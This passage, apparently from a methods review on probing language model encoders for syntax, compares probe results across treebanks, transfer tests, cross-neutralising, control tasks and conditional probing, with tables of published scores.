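| Remainder | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

In the first column, the task accounts for more than forty times as much variation as the corpus. This task effect includes a difference in spread that may only reflect how the two tasks are scored. The labelling curves span 12 to 14 points from lowest to highest, and the prediction curves only about 6. Rescaling every curve to the same spread cuts the task's share of the variation to 5.5%.

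The choice of layers affects the result even more. Layers 0 and 1 account for 83% of the task's share in the first column. Labelling improves by more than eight points between layers 0 and 2, while newswire arc prediction improves by one. Without layers 0 and 1, the task accounts for 1.8% of the variation, and the corpus and the remainder together account for 1.6%. From layer 2 upwards, the curves for the two tasks have nearly the same shape, and the corpus has about as much influence as the task. For these curves, the claim that probes respond to the task and not to the data therefore applies mostly to the lowest layers.

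Most of the variation is common to all four curves in every column. BERT-base scores best in its upper middle layers on both tasks and both corpora. This pattern is real, but a researcher would find it with any treebank and dependency task, so it is weak evidence about syntax in particular.

The split also leaves out the overall level of the scores, because it starts by subtracting each curve's average. The corpus clearly affects that level, as newswire scores average 2.0 points higher than web text scores in arc prediction and 3.0 points higher in labelling.

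Liu and colleagues also trained copies of ELMo's network on the same Penn Treebank sentences, each with the labels of a different task, then froze the networks and probed them on other datasets. For tagging web text, the first layer of the network trained on newswire tagging scored 90.5%, compared with 89.3% for the network trained on dependency labelling and 83.5% for one trained to predict the label of a word's great-grandparent in the phrase-structure tree. For dependency labelling on web text, training on newswire dependency labelling gave the largest gain.

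What a network learns about a task from newswire carries over to web text, and related tasks carry over nearly as well. However, these networks learned from grammatical labels, so the result shows that the tasks are much the same on both corpora, but not what a language model learns without labels.

### Results that changed with the corpus

BERT-base is a favourable case. The OpenAI transformer, the first of the GPT models, has a tagging curve that changes completely with the corpus:

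| OpenAI transformer, tagging | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 93.3 | 92.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Web text | 89.9 | 85.3 | 91.3 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 90.9 |

Over all thirteen layers, the two tagging curves correlate at only 0.46, compared with 0.98 for arc prediction with the same encoder. Someone who had tested only this encoder on tagging would have concluded that layer curves depend heavily on the data. The web curve jumps by more than four points between neighbouring layers, which looks more like the result of probes failing to train properly than a property of web text. But the tables give one score per probe, so confirming this would require a rerun with several seeds.

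The ranking of encoders also changes between newswire and web text. The table gives each encoder's tagging score at its best layer, with its rank in brackets, and the number of points it loses on web text.

| Encoder | Tagging, newswire | Tagging, web | Loss, tagging | Loss, arc prediction | Loss, arc labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo (4-layer) | 97.31 (1) | 95.60 (3) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
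| ELMo (original) | 97.26 (2) | 95.61 (2) | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| ELMo (transformer) | 97.09 (3) | 95.13 (5) | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| BERT-base | 96.95 (4) | 95.21 (4) | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| BERT-large | 96.73 (5) | 95.80 (1) | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI transformer | 93.82 (6) | 91.28 (6) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The rank correlation for $n$ encoders is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the change in an encoder's rank between the two treebanks. For tagging, the squared changes add up to 24, so the correlation for the six encoders is $1 - 144/210 = 0.31$. This modest agreement comes entirely from the OpenAI transformer, which ranks last on both treebanks. Without it, the correlation is −0.2. When the probes instead read a learned mix of all the layers, the correlation for all six encoders is −0.03.

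The gaps behind these ranks are small, and without repeated seeds it is unclear which are real. A rank correlation treats a gap of 0.01 points the same as a larger one, and the top two ELMo models on web text are only that far apart. Rankings agree better for the dependency tasks, with correlations of 0.60 for arc prediction and 0.71 for labelling.

The losses help show whether ELMo's training on newswire caused some of the reshuffling. In both dependency tasks, all three versions of ELMo lose more than either BERT model. But the OpenAI transformer, which was trained on books, loses about as much as the original ELMo. BERT was trained on four times as much text as either of them, which may explain its smaller losses as much as ELMo's newswire training does.

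Baselines shift as well. Liu and colleagues used GloVe's context-free vectors as a baseline, to show how much an encoder gains from context. A probe on GloVe tags newswire with 90.49% accuracy and web text with 83.93%. Whether the two corpora agree about the value of context depends on how the gain is expressed:

| | Newswire | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 90.49% | 83.93% |
| BERT-base, best layer | 96.95% | 95.21% |
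| Gain in points | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| Share of GloVe's errors removed | 68% | 70% |

Context seems to add nearly twice as many points on web text as on newswire, but it removes almost the same share of the errors in both. Each figure is correct, but reporting only one would mislead readers about how far the corpora agree.

The greater ambiguity of web words probably explains only part of GloVe's 6.6-point drop, because BERT's layer 0, which also has hardly any context, drops by only 3.2. A likely reason for the difference is that unusual spellings are common on the web, and GloVe has no vector for a spelling outside its vocabulary, while BERT builds rare words from pieces. If so, using GloVe as the baseline would exaggerate the value of context on web text.

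### The wider literature and newer models

The shape shared by BERT-base's curves matches a wider finding in the literature. Graichen and colleagues coded 56 probing studies for the layers where syntactic information was easiest to recover, and the middle layers came up most often. Those studies use many corpora, so the agreement is broad, though loose. The reviewers found that the line between "middle" and "upper" layers varies from study to study. They also stress that most authors call the middle layers stronger without claiming that other layers lack the information.

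Evidence that probing discriminates between syntactic phenomena is harder to find. The review shows no substantial differences between phenomena in how often probing studies succeed. Yet when researchers test the models' behavior, accuracy is above average for parts of speech and agreement, and below average for hierarchical structure and negation. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further evidence that successful probing does not reliably measure the quality of a model's syntactic representations. They coded each study only as a success, a failure or mixed, so they may have missed finer differences. Even so, a method that gives positive results for nearly everything discriminates poorly, as the social intelligence test did.

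Newer studies of large language models rarely allow this check, because they tend to train their probes on a single treebank. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) used the Penn Treebank and found that, for most of its models, the best layer for predicting heads was in the first half of the network. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) also used the Penn Treebank, but with dependency trees from a conversion method published in 2006, before UD existed. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trained its probes on the English Web Treebank and then applied them to specially written questions and similar sentences.

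In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) also trained their probes on the web treebank. They probed layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, which is halfway up the first two models and two-thirds of the way up the third. For BERT-large, this choice is consistent with the older tables, where arc prediction peaks at layer 17 on both newswire and web text.

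Comparing the results of such papers would be a poor substitute for a controlled comparison, since the papers differ in too many ways. Even the web treebank varies slightly between studies. Diego-Simón and colleagues removed all sentences with web or email addresses, which makes the remaining text a little more like edited prose.

Their results do suggest which differences between treebanks would matter. The probes did worse when a word was far from its head or deep in the tree. In simple invented sentences, a distance of three words between subject and verb was enough to lower accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictability of the words made little difference. A second treebank with longer or more deeply nested sentences should therefore lower the scores of this kind of probe, while one with more unusual vocabulary but equally simple sentences might hardly change them.

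*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) makes a discriminant comparison, though for grammaticality rather than for tags or dependencies. Each probe was trained to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for one phenomenon, then tested on that phenomenon and on others. Accuracy was higher within a phenomenon, by 14.0% on average in what the paper calls the critical region of the sentence and by 6.6% in the final region. But the probes still picked up a signal on phenomena they hadn't been trained on. The paper concludes that the signal is largely general. If each probe had been tested only on its own phenomenon, the same scores could have been mistaken for evidence of dozens of separate pieces of grammatical knowledge.

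The equivalent experiment for dependencies would be easy to run. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* both use a structural probe that maps each word's vector to 64 numbers. Training that probe on both treebanks in UD, with one encoder and several seeds, would give the same-task comparison. A second task on the same sentences, preferably a non-syntactic one, would show whether the agreement between the corpora has anything to do with syntax.

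## Training on one corpus and testing on another

A researcher who has trained a probe on each of two treebanks can also run the transfer test by evaluating each probe on the other treebank.

### Reading the two-by-two table

Here are invented results for two tagging probes:

| Invented accuracy | Tested on news | Tested on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on news | 97% | 89% |
| Trained on tweets | 94% | 91% |

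The cells with 97% and 91% are the replication scores, and the other two are the transfer scores. It is tempting to read along the rows and say that the news probe loses eight points on tweets. But tweets are harder to tag, and even a probe trained on them gets only 91%. The fair comparison is down a column. If $s_{AB}$ is the score of a probe trained on corpus $A$ and tested on corpus $B$, then

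$$\text{loss}_{A \to B} = s_{BB} - s_{AB}$$

The loss is two points from news to tweets and three points from tweets to news. The tweet probe would seem to gain three points by moving to news if we instead compared the scores within its row.

Comparing down a column also lets the researcher use McNemar's paired test, because both probes tag the same test words. The training sets should again have the same number of words, since the loss can be negative if $A$ is much larger than $B$.

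A loss of two points may be large or small, depending on how much there was to lose. Dividing by the gain over a baseline $b_B$ on the target corpus gives the share of the gain that survives:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{s_{AB} - b_B}{s_{BB} - b_B}$$

Suppose that tagging every word in the tweets as a noun is right 25% of the time. The news probe then keeps 64 of the 66 percentage points gained over that baseline, or 97%. But if a probe on the context-free vectors of layer 0 gets 85% on tweets, the news probe keeps only 4 of the 6 points that context adds, or 67%. The second baseline is more useful for claims about contextual vectors.

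### Published losses on unseen topics

Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, measured how much probe scores drop on new topics within one corpus of 25,492 arguments about eight topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy. They trained linear probes either on the same topics as the test sentences or on different ones. The software library spaCy produced all the tags and dependency labels, so the annotator is the same for every topic. The scores are macro F1, which weights rare and common labels equally and is therefore much lower than accuracy.

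| Encoder | Tagging, same topics | Tagging, new topics | Loss | Dependencies, same topics | Dependencies, new topics | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 80.2 | 78.0 | 2.2 | 43.8 | 39.5 | 4.3 |
| BART | 75.4 | 74.1 | 1.3 | 36.5 | 36.9 | −0.4 |
| BERT | 68.5 | 67.5 | 1.0 | 25.4 | 25.6 | −0.2 |
| DeBERTa | 73.7 | 74.6 | −0.9 | 32.8 | 29.9 | 2.9 |
| RoBERTa | 64.0 | 65.5 | −1.5 | 25.1 | 23.6 | 1.5 |
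| ELECTRA | 75.3 | 75.3 | 0.0 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | 63.5 | 61.9 | 1.6 | 25.2 | 23.9 | 1.3 |
| GloVe | 26.5 | 26.2 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 11.9 | 0.2 |

The average loss on new topics is 0.5 points for tagging, 1.2 for dependencies, 4.5 for recognising names and 11.0 for deciding whether an argument is for or against something. The BERT tagging probe keeps 98% of its gain over GloVe's same-topic score when tested on new topics, calculated as (67.5 − 26.5)/(68.5 − 26.5). The ALBERT dependency probe, which has the largest loss in the table, keeps 86%.

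New vocabulary could explain all of the average drop in tagging scores. For five of the encoders, the share of test words absent from the probe's training data rose from 14% to 19% on new topics, and probes scored about 15 points lower on such words than overall. An increase of five percentage points in these words would therefore lower the score by about 0.75 points, although macro F1 doesn't add up exactly this way.

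The encoder's own training data may matter too. A 12-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 2.9 points lower on dependencies on new topics than on the same topics, while a version trained on the same data with duplicates removed scored about the same on both (45.3 on the same topics and 45.4 on new ones). This is only one pair of models, so it is weak evidence at most.

### Why transfer is the stricter test

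As in the invented example of nouns in news and chat, two probes can score alike while using different directions in the vector space. Real encoders leave room for this, because many entries of their vectors carry overlapping information. Training can therefore settle on any of a large number of weight vectors that do about equally well on the training corpus but may do very differently on another. For transfer, the direction learned from $A$ also has to separate the tags in $B$. With two tags, this means that

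$$w_A^\top (\mu_1^B - \mu_0^B)$$

has to be large compared with the spread of $w_A^\top h$ within each tag. Here $w_A$ holds the weights learned on $A$, and $\mu_1^B$ and $\mu_0^B$ are the average vectors of the two tags in $B$. A probe that passes can't owe its score to a cue found only in $A$, though it may still rely on one that both corpora share.

Comparing the weights of two probes directly can be misleading. Because of the overlapping information in the representations, probes trained on two random halves of one treebank can have quite different weights and still make nearly the same predictions. Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ also changes the weights without changing any prediction. Any comparison of weights therefore needs a reference value from probes trained on two halves of one corpus.

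### DepProbe on thirteen treebanks

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, in effect extended the two-by-two table to thirteen by thirteen. Their probe, DepProbe, is linear and produces complete labelled trees from mBERT's vectors. One matrix predicts the distance between any two words in the tree, as in the structural probe, and another gives each word a probability for each of the 37 UD relations. DepProbe then builds the tree as follows:

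1. It takes the word with the highest probability of being the root.
2. It finds the word outside the tree that is closest to any word already in it, and attaches it there.
3. It gives the new word its most probable label other than root.
4. It repeats the last two steps until every word is in the tree.

The arcs always point away from the root, so DepProbe doesn't need the separate depth matrix that Kulmizev and colleagues used.

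Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained DepProbe on UD treebanks in 13 languages and tested each probe on all 13. They did the same with the depth-matrix probe, which doesn't predict labels, and with a full parser that fine-tunes mBERT. The table gives average scores, some of which are calculated from rounded differences in the paper and may be off by a point.

| | Own treebank | Other treebanks | Loss |
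|---|---|---|---|
| DepProbe, heads and labels (LAS) | 60 | 22 | 38 |
| DepProbe, heads only (UAS) | 67 | 38 | 29 |
| Depth-matrix probe, heads only (UAS) | 70 | 36 | 34 |
| Full parser, heads and labels (LAS) | 88 | 35 | 53 |
| Full parser, heads only (UAS) | 91 | 52 | 39 |

The depth-matrix probe finds heads better than DepProbe on the treebank it was trained on, but DepProbe finds them better on other treebanks. A researcher would therefore choose a different probe depending on whether they tested replication or transfer.

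The losses are very large because each new treebank here is also in a new language. Words, word order, text and annotators all change together, so the table can't show which matters most. Losses should be much smaller between two treebanks in the same language, as they were for the full parsers trained on GUM and EWT.

DepProbe's LAS scores have a correlation of 0.97 with the full parser's over the 169 combinations. These include the 13 in which a treebank is paired with itself, which probably raise the correlation because both systems do best there. Given two candidate source treebanks, DepProbe and the parser rank the same one higher about 94% of the time. This figure comes from a weighted rank correlation $\tau$ of 0.88, converted by $(\tau + 1)/2$. The paper describes it as how often DepProbe identifies the best source treebank, but picking the best of twelve is harder than picking the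 better of two.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also compared the probes' matrices directly, using the angles between the subspaces that the matrices pick out. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $Q_A^\top Q_B$ give the angles:

$$\theta_i = \arccos \sigma_i$$

An average angle of 0° means that the probes use the same subspace, and 90° means that their subspaces are orthogonal. Even random subspaces have an average angle below 90°. For two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is 128/768, or one sixth.

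These angles correlated less strongly with the parser's transfer scores (LAS) than DepProbe's own transfer scores did. The correlation was 0.73 for the relation matrices, 0.68 for the distance matrices and 0.62 for the depth matrices, compared with 0.97 for DepProbe's transfer scores. If labelled data is available for both corpora, running the probe on the other corpus is simpler and more informative than measuring angles.

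### Cross-neutralising

Another way to compare what two corpora have in common is to remove information estimated on one of them from the vectors of the other. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, did this for part-of-speech tags and dependency labels in English, Italian and Greek UD treebanks. Their method, cross-neutralising, relies on centroids, the average vectors of all the words in a class:

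1. Train a probe on the target corpus, and record its accuracy for each tag.
2. On the other corpus, collect the words $V_t$ that a probe predicts to have tag $t$, and average their vectors to get the centroid $u_t = \frac{1}{|V_t|}\sum_{v \in V_t} v$.
3. Subtract $u_t$ from the vectors of the target words.
4. Run the target probe again without retraining it, and measure how far its accuracy falls.

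Suppose chat nouns lie near (3, 0) and chat verbs near (−3, 0), and the probe classifies a word as a noun if its first number is positive. If news nouns also average (3, 0), subtracting their centroid moves the chat nouns to about (0, 0), where the probe does no better than chance. If news nouns average (0, 3), the chat nouns move to about (3, −3), and the probe still classifies them as nouns. The drop in accuracy therefore shows how similarly the model represents nouns in the two corpora.

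The cross-language tests used XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, and its probes reached 95.5% to 97.9% accuracy for tagging and 91.4% to 94.8% for dependency labels. When Starace and colleagues subtracted the centroid of each English tag from the vectors of Italian words with the same tag, accuracy fell by about 70% on average. Greek showed a similar but milder pattern. Accuracy also fell across related tags. Subtracting the English noun centroid cut accuracy on Italian numerals by 48%, and subtracting the English adjective centroid cut accuracy on Italian adverbs by 47%.

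Not every pattern held across languages. In a test within each language, subtracting the centroid for pronouns reduced accuracy on the subject relation by 56% in English, but by only 5% and 2% in the other two languages. One likely reason is that Italian and Greek often leave out subject pronouns.

One weakness is that a centroid includes what all words share as well as what distinguishes its class. Subtracting the centroid moves the vectors away from the region where the probe was trained, which could lower accuracy even if the tags had nothing in common. Starace and colleagues subtracted random vectors as a control and found little change, but random vectors don't contain the part that all words share. A better control would be to subtract the average vector of all words, or to remove that average from each centroid first.

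When two corpora are in the same language, the natural baseline is how much the target corpus's own centroids hurt the probe. If news centroids hurt the chat probe nearly as much as chat centroids do, the two corpora mark the tags in much the same way.

### Harder sentences from the same treebank

A second corpus often contains longer sentences or less typical uses of words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, isolated such differences by splitting the English Web Treebank into easy and hard examples. They trained one probe on the easy examples and a control probe on all the training examples, then tested both on the hard ones. The gap between the two probes' scores is a transfer loss that occurs with no change of source or annotation guidelines. All the probes used BERT-base representations and had one hidden layer.

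| What makes an example hard | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence has more than 29 words; training sentences have fewer than 17 | Tagging | Mostly 1–2 points below the control |
| Arc spans more than 4 words; training arcs link neighbouring words | Arc labelling | At most 46% accuracy |
| Same, but training arcs span up to 2 words | Arc labelling | At most 62%, against up to 85% for the control |
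| Word doesn't have its most frequent tag | Tagging | 23–42 points below a standard test |

A corpus with longer sentences should therefore reduce a tagging probe's accuracy very little. The result for arcs is harder to interpret because the labels also change with length. Relations such as det often link neighbouring words, while long arcs more often join clauses, so short arcs provide few training examples of the labels a probe needs for long ones. This probably explains some of the failure.

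The tag result is more worrying. Every word form in the easy set has only one tag, so a probe can do well by memorising words. It then fails on words whose correct tag differs from the memorised one. These words are hard under any training, since even the control was 11 to 35 points below the standard score, but the probe trained on easy words did worse. Two corpora in which most words have their usual tag could give matching high scores without testing whether the probe has only memorised words.

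The split can also change how accuracy varies across layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann defined another hard set as the examples that the probes were slow to learn. On these examples, accuracy kept falling towards the upper layers instead of peaking in the middle. This definition depends on the kind of probe used in the test, so it is less useful for describing a corpus than sentence length or arc length.

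### Proficiency and grammaticality

Recent work has tested transfer more strictly for two other properties than is usual for tagging, with apparently opposite results. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) probed for the proficiency of language learners. They used seven encoders, five types of probe, and 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages. Each essay was graded on the European scale from A1 (beginner) upwards. They first trained and tested the probes on a mixture of all nine corpora, then trained on eight and tested on the ninth, leaving out each corpus in turn.

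They measured agreement with the graders using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones.

| Average kappa | Mixture of all corpora | Left-out corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Baseline using only essay, sentence and word length | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Advantage of the probes | 0.141 | 0.043 |

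The grades were distributed very differently from corpus to corpus. In the Italian corpus, 804 of 806 essays were at B1 or below, while in one of the English corpora, 487 of 488 were at B1 or above. A probe trained on the mixture could do fairly well just by recognising the corpus. The grading methods differed too. Some corpora have exam ratings, one has crowd-sourced rankings, and another uses the level of the learner's course.

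The result is good evidence against trusting the mixed score, but weaker evidence that the encoders lack a general representation of proficiency. In five of the nine cases, leaving out a corpus also removed its language. Kappa also tends to be lower when a test set covers a narrow range of grades, as single corpora often do. The simple baseline, which doesn't use the encoders' vectors, also lost 0.110.

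Grammaticality probes carried over much better. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newswire and books and made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained linear probes to tell the originals from the damaged versions, then tested the probes on human-judged sentences. On three English benchmarks, the probes separated good sentences from bad better than the probabilities the language models assigned to them.

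The same English probes also worked to some extent in six other languages. The measure is the chance that a random acceptable sentence scores higher than a random unacceptable one, so guessing gives 0.50. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, the model with the best transfer:

| | Swedish | Dutch | Italian | Russian | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
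| English-trained probe | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

On pairs of sentences that differed only in plausibility, the probes did worse than sentence probability, so they hadn't simply learned to detect odd sentences. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than those trained on English.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* used an even simpler probe, a single direction equal to the difference between the average vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It computed that direction from sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 datasets from a different benchmark. A probe counted as successful if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13% of the datasets for the smallest of the 25 models to 94% for Qwen3-14B. Directions computed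 from English sentences also worked in other languages, though performance fell slightly for the Llama models and steeply for OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

The paper includes a test much like cross-neutralising. If $\theta$ is a probe's direction and $\varphi$ is the average direction from other grammaticality datasets, then

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \varphi}{\lVert \varphi \rVert^2}\, \varphi$$

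removes what they have in common. After this, the probes could no longer detect grammaticality. Removing directions for properties such as plausibility and truth made almost no difference. This is stronger evidence of a common direction than the transfer scores alone.

The results for proficiency and grammaticality differ less than the papers' titles suggest, because the papers judge success by different standards. In the proficiency study, a kappa of 0.379 is above chance but counts as a failure because it is well below the score on the mixture. In the grammaticality studies, results above chance or above sentence probability count as generalisation. The multilingual table doesn't compare these results with those of a probe trained on Dutch or Japanese judgments, so it can't be used to calculate the loss shown in the two-by-two table. Many grammaticality datasets also contain equal numbers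 of good and bad sentences in closely matched pairs, so they don't have the uneven labels that made the learner corpora so difficult.

### Finding the cause of a failed transfer

If a probe trained on $A$ does badly on $B$ but a probe trained on $B$ does well, $B$'s vectors must contain usable information. There are several reasons why the first probe might miss it:

| Possible cause | Typical sign | Extra test |
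|---|---|---|
| Labels have different frequencies | The probe predicts labels that are common in $A$ too often | Correct the probe for the label frequencies in $B$ |
| Annotation differs | Errors cluster in a few words or constructions | Have one automatic tagger label both corpora |
| The probe relies on a cue found only in $A$ | Errors are common wherever the cue is missing | Train one probe on half of each corpus |
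| The encoder marks the property differently in $B$ | The probe trained on both does worse than the separate probes | Subtract $A$'s centroids from $B$'s vectors |

The correction for label frequencies needs no retraining. If tag $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k^A$ of one corpus and $\pi_k^B$ of the other, the researcher adjusts the constant that the probe adds to that tag's score:

$$b_k' = b_k + \log \frac{\pi_k^B}{\pi_k^A}$$

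If nouns fall from 30% of the words in news to 15% in chat, correcting the probe for this change lowers its score for nouns by $\log 2$, or 0.69. The correction assumes that the encoder represents nouns the same way in both corpora. A change of genre may also shift every vector by the same amount. The researcher can test for this by subtracting each corpus's average vector before applying the probe, giving each tag equal weight in the average so that label frequencies don't affect it.

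An automatic tagger makes mistakes, but it follows the same conventions on both corpora. If the probe's score drops five points with the original labels and one point with the tagger's labels, most of the original drop probably comes from differences in annotation. It is still worth checking a sample of the errors by hand, because the tagger may be less accurate on $B$.

A probe trained on half of each corpus can succeed even if the encoder marks nouns differently in the two corpora. In the invented encoder where the first number marks nouns in news and the second marks them in chat, a linear probe could add the two numbers and do reasonably well on both. Centroids help show whether the corpora also share a way of marking nouns. In this encoder, the noun and verb centroids would differ in the first number for news and the second for chat, so subtracting one corpus's centroids would leave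 the other's probe mostly unharmed. But if the encoder also had a common way of marking nouns, the news centroids would contain it even if the news probe had used an easier cue instead, and subtracting them would damage the chat probe.

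## Explanations that agreement does not rule out

Even when a probe's results replicate or transfer, the probe may rely on a shortcut that works in both corpora, such as memorizing which words are usually nouns. Agreement between corpora is evidence against an explanation only if we would expect the results to differ under that explanation.

### How agreement changes the odds

Suppose that a tagging probe scores well on newswire and a researcher has three explanations in mind:

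- grammar: the vectors mark the part of speech that each word has in its sentence;
- a local cue: the probe relies on something found only in newswire, such as the fixed phrasing of stock market reports;
- a shared cue: the probe relies on something found in newswire and web text alike, such as each word's usual tag.

The researcher repeats the experiment on web text and gets a similar result. This was likely under grammar or a shared cue, but unlikely under a local cue. With invented probabilities, Bayes' rule gives:

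| Explanation | Probability at first | Chance of agreement if true | After two corpora agree | After three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 50% | 90% | 65% | 70% |
| Local cue | 30% | 20% | 9% | 2% |
| Shared cue | 20% | 90% | 26% | 28% |

Each new probability is the old one times the chance of agreement, divided by the sum of these products over all three explanations. For grammar after two corpora, that is 0.45/0.69. The local cue almost drops out, but grammar started two and a half times as probable as the shared cue, and it stays that way:

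$$\frac{P(\text{grammar} \mid \text{agreement})}{P(\text{shared} \mid \text{agreement})} = \frac{0.9}{0.9} \times \frac{0.5}{0.2} = 2.5$$

However many corpora agree, the probability that the probe relies on grammar can't rise above 5/7, or 71%. A test can raise it much further if grammar and the shared cue would lead to different results. Suppose the probe also does well on words that don't have their usual tag, and that this had an 80% chance under grammar and a 10% chance under either cue. After only two corpora, that result would raise the probability of grammar from 65% to 94%.

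In practice, a shared cue may be stronger in one corpus than in the other, which would make the score there somewhat higher and could change the ratio slightly. The explanations can also be true together, because a probe can use grammar for some words and a shortcut for others. It is then useful to measure how much of the score depends on each.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, give a formal version of a related problem. If $T$ is the tag, $R$ the vector, $p$ the true relation between them and $q$ the probe's estimate of it, the probe's average loss is

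$$H(p, q) = H(T) - I(T; R) + KL(p \,\|\, q)$$

The loss can be low because the vectors carry a lot of information about the tags (a high $I$) or because the probe has learned the task well (a low $KL$). Nobody can calculate either term exactly, and testing on a second corpus only gives another loss that combines the two. Separating them also wouldn't isolate shared cues, because $I$ counts any information that helps predict the tag, including which word the vector stands for.

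### Each word's usual tag

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can memorise words. Their control task gives every word type a random tag and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so "book" might always count as an adverb. The probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. For dependencies, each word type always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, again at random. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo on the Penn Treebank:

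| Probe | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Finding heads | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bilinear for heads) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The three tagging probes score about equally well on tagging, but the control task shows how much the larger ones can memorise. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced control accuracy to 80.6%, while tagging accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The probes in the Dutch study were also large, so their matching curves may partly reflect where the encoders store word identity.

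Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second at tagging (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. Voita and Titov found the first layer ahead of the second on two datasets, and easier access to word identity could have contributed to both results.

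Selectivity can differ between corpora simply because one has more test words that don't occur in its training text. Apart from lucky guesses, control accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that do occur there. Suppose that share is 98% in a large treebank and 88% in a small one, and that a probe which memorises perfectly scores 97% on the real tags in both. Its selectivity would be about −1 percentage point on the large treebank and 9 on the small one. Matching the training sizes and scoring the control task only on seen words removes most of this problem.

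Critics have also attacked the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" must be always a noun or always a verb in a control task, so the task looks little like language and the ideal model for it only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on a tagging control task, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels keep the encoder from helping. This doubt seems justified, since the probe uses the encoder's vectors to identify each word.

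Control tasks remain in use, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but context-free vectors could also produce high selectivity on them. Nouns have similar vectors even without context, so a linear probe can learn roughly where the nouns lie, which helps with real tags and hardly at all with random ones. BERT-base's layer 0 supports 90% tagging accuracy on newswire with almost no information about the rest of the sentence. Some writers now expect too much of control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

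### What the context adds

A common remedy is to subtract the score of a context-free baseline from the probe's score. This can go wrong when the layer and the baseline hold different information. For example, if 90 of 100 words have their usual tag, the baseline gets those 90 right. A probe on a layer that encodes only the tags of the other ten might get 30 right. Subtraction then gives −60, even though the layer has the information needed to tag the ten words the baseline gets wrong.

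Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the baseline to both probes. If $B$ is the context-free vector and $h$ the vector at the layer under study, they compute

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

where the brackets join two vectors end to end and the zeros only fill the space. In the imaginary case, the first probe gets 100 words right and the second 90, so the layer receives credit for ten.

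They tried this on ELMo with the OntoNotes corpus, measuring how many bits of usable information each layer adds about the label:

| | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency relations | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Layer 1 stays ahead, but its lead in tagging falls by half. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, tagging information seemed to fade in the upper layers under subtraction. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available at layer 0 faded, while the part from context lasted into much higher layers.

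The BERT-base curves for newswire and web text both decline slightly after the middle layers. This may be because the later layers lose information about word identity rather than grammar, in which case the decline would appear on any corpus. Conditional probing on both treebanks would show whether this explanation is right, and would require one extra probe per corpus.

### Repeated test items and untrained encoders

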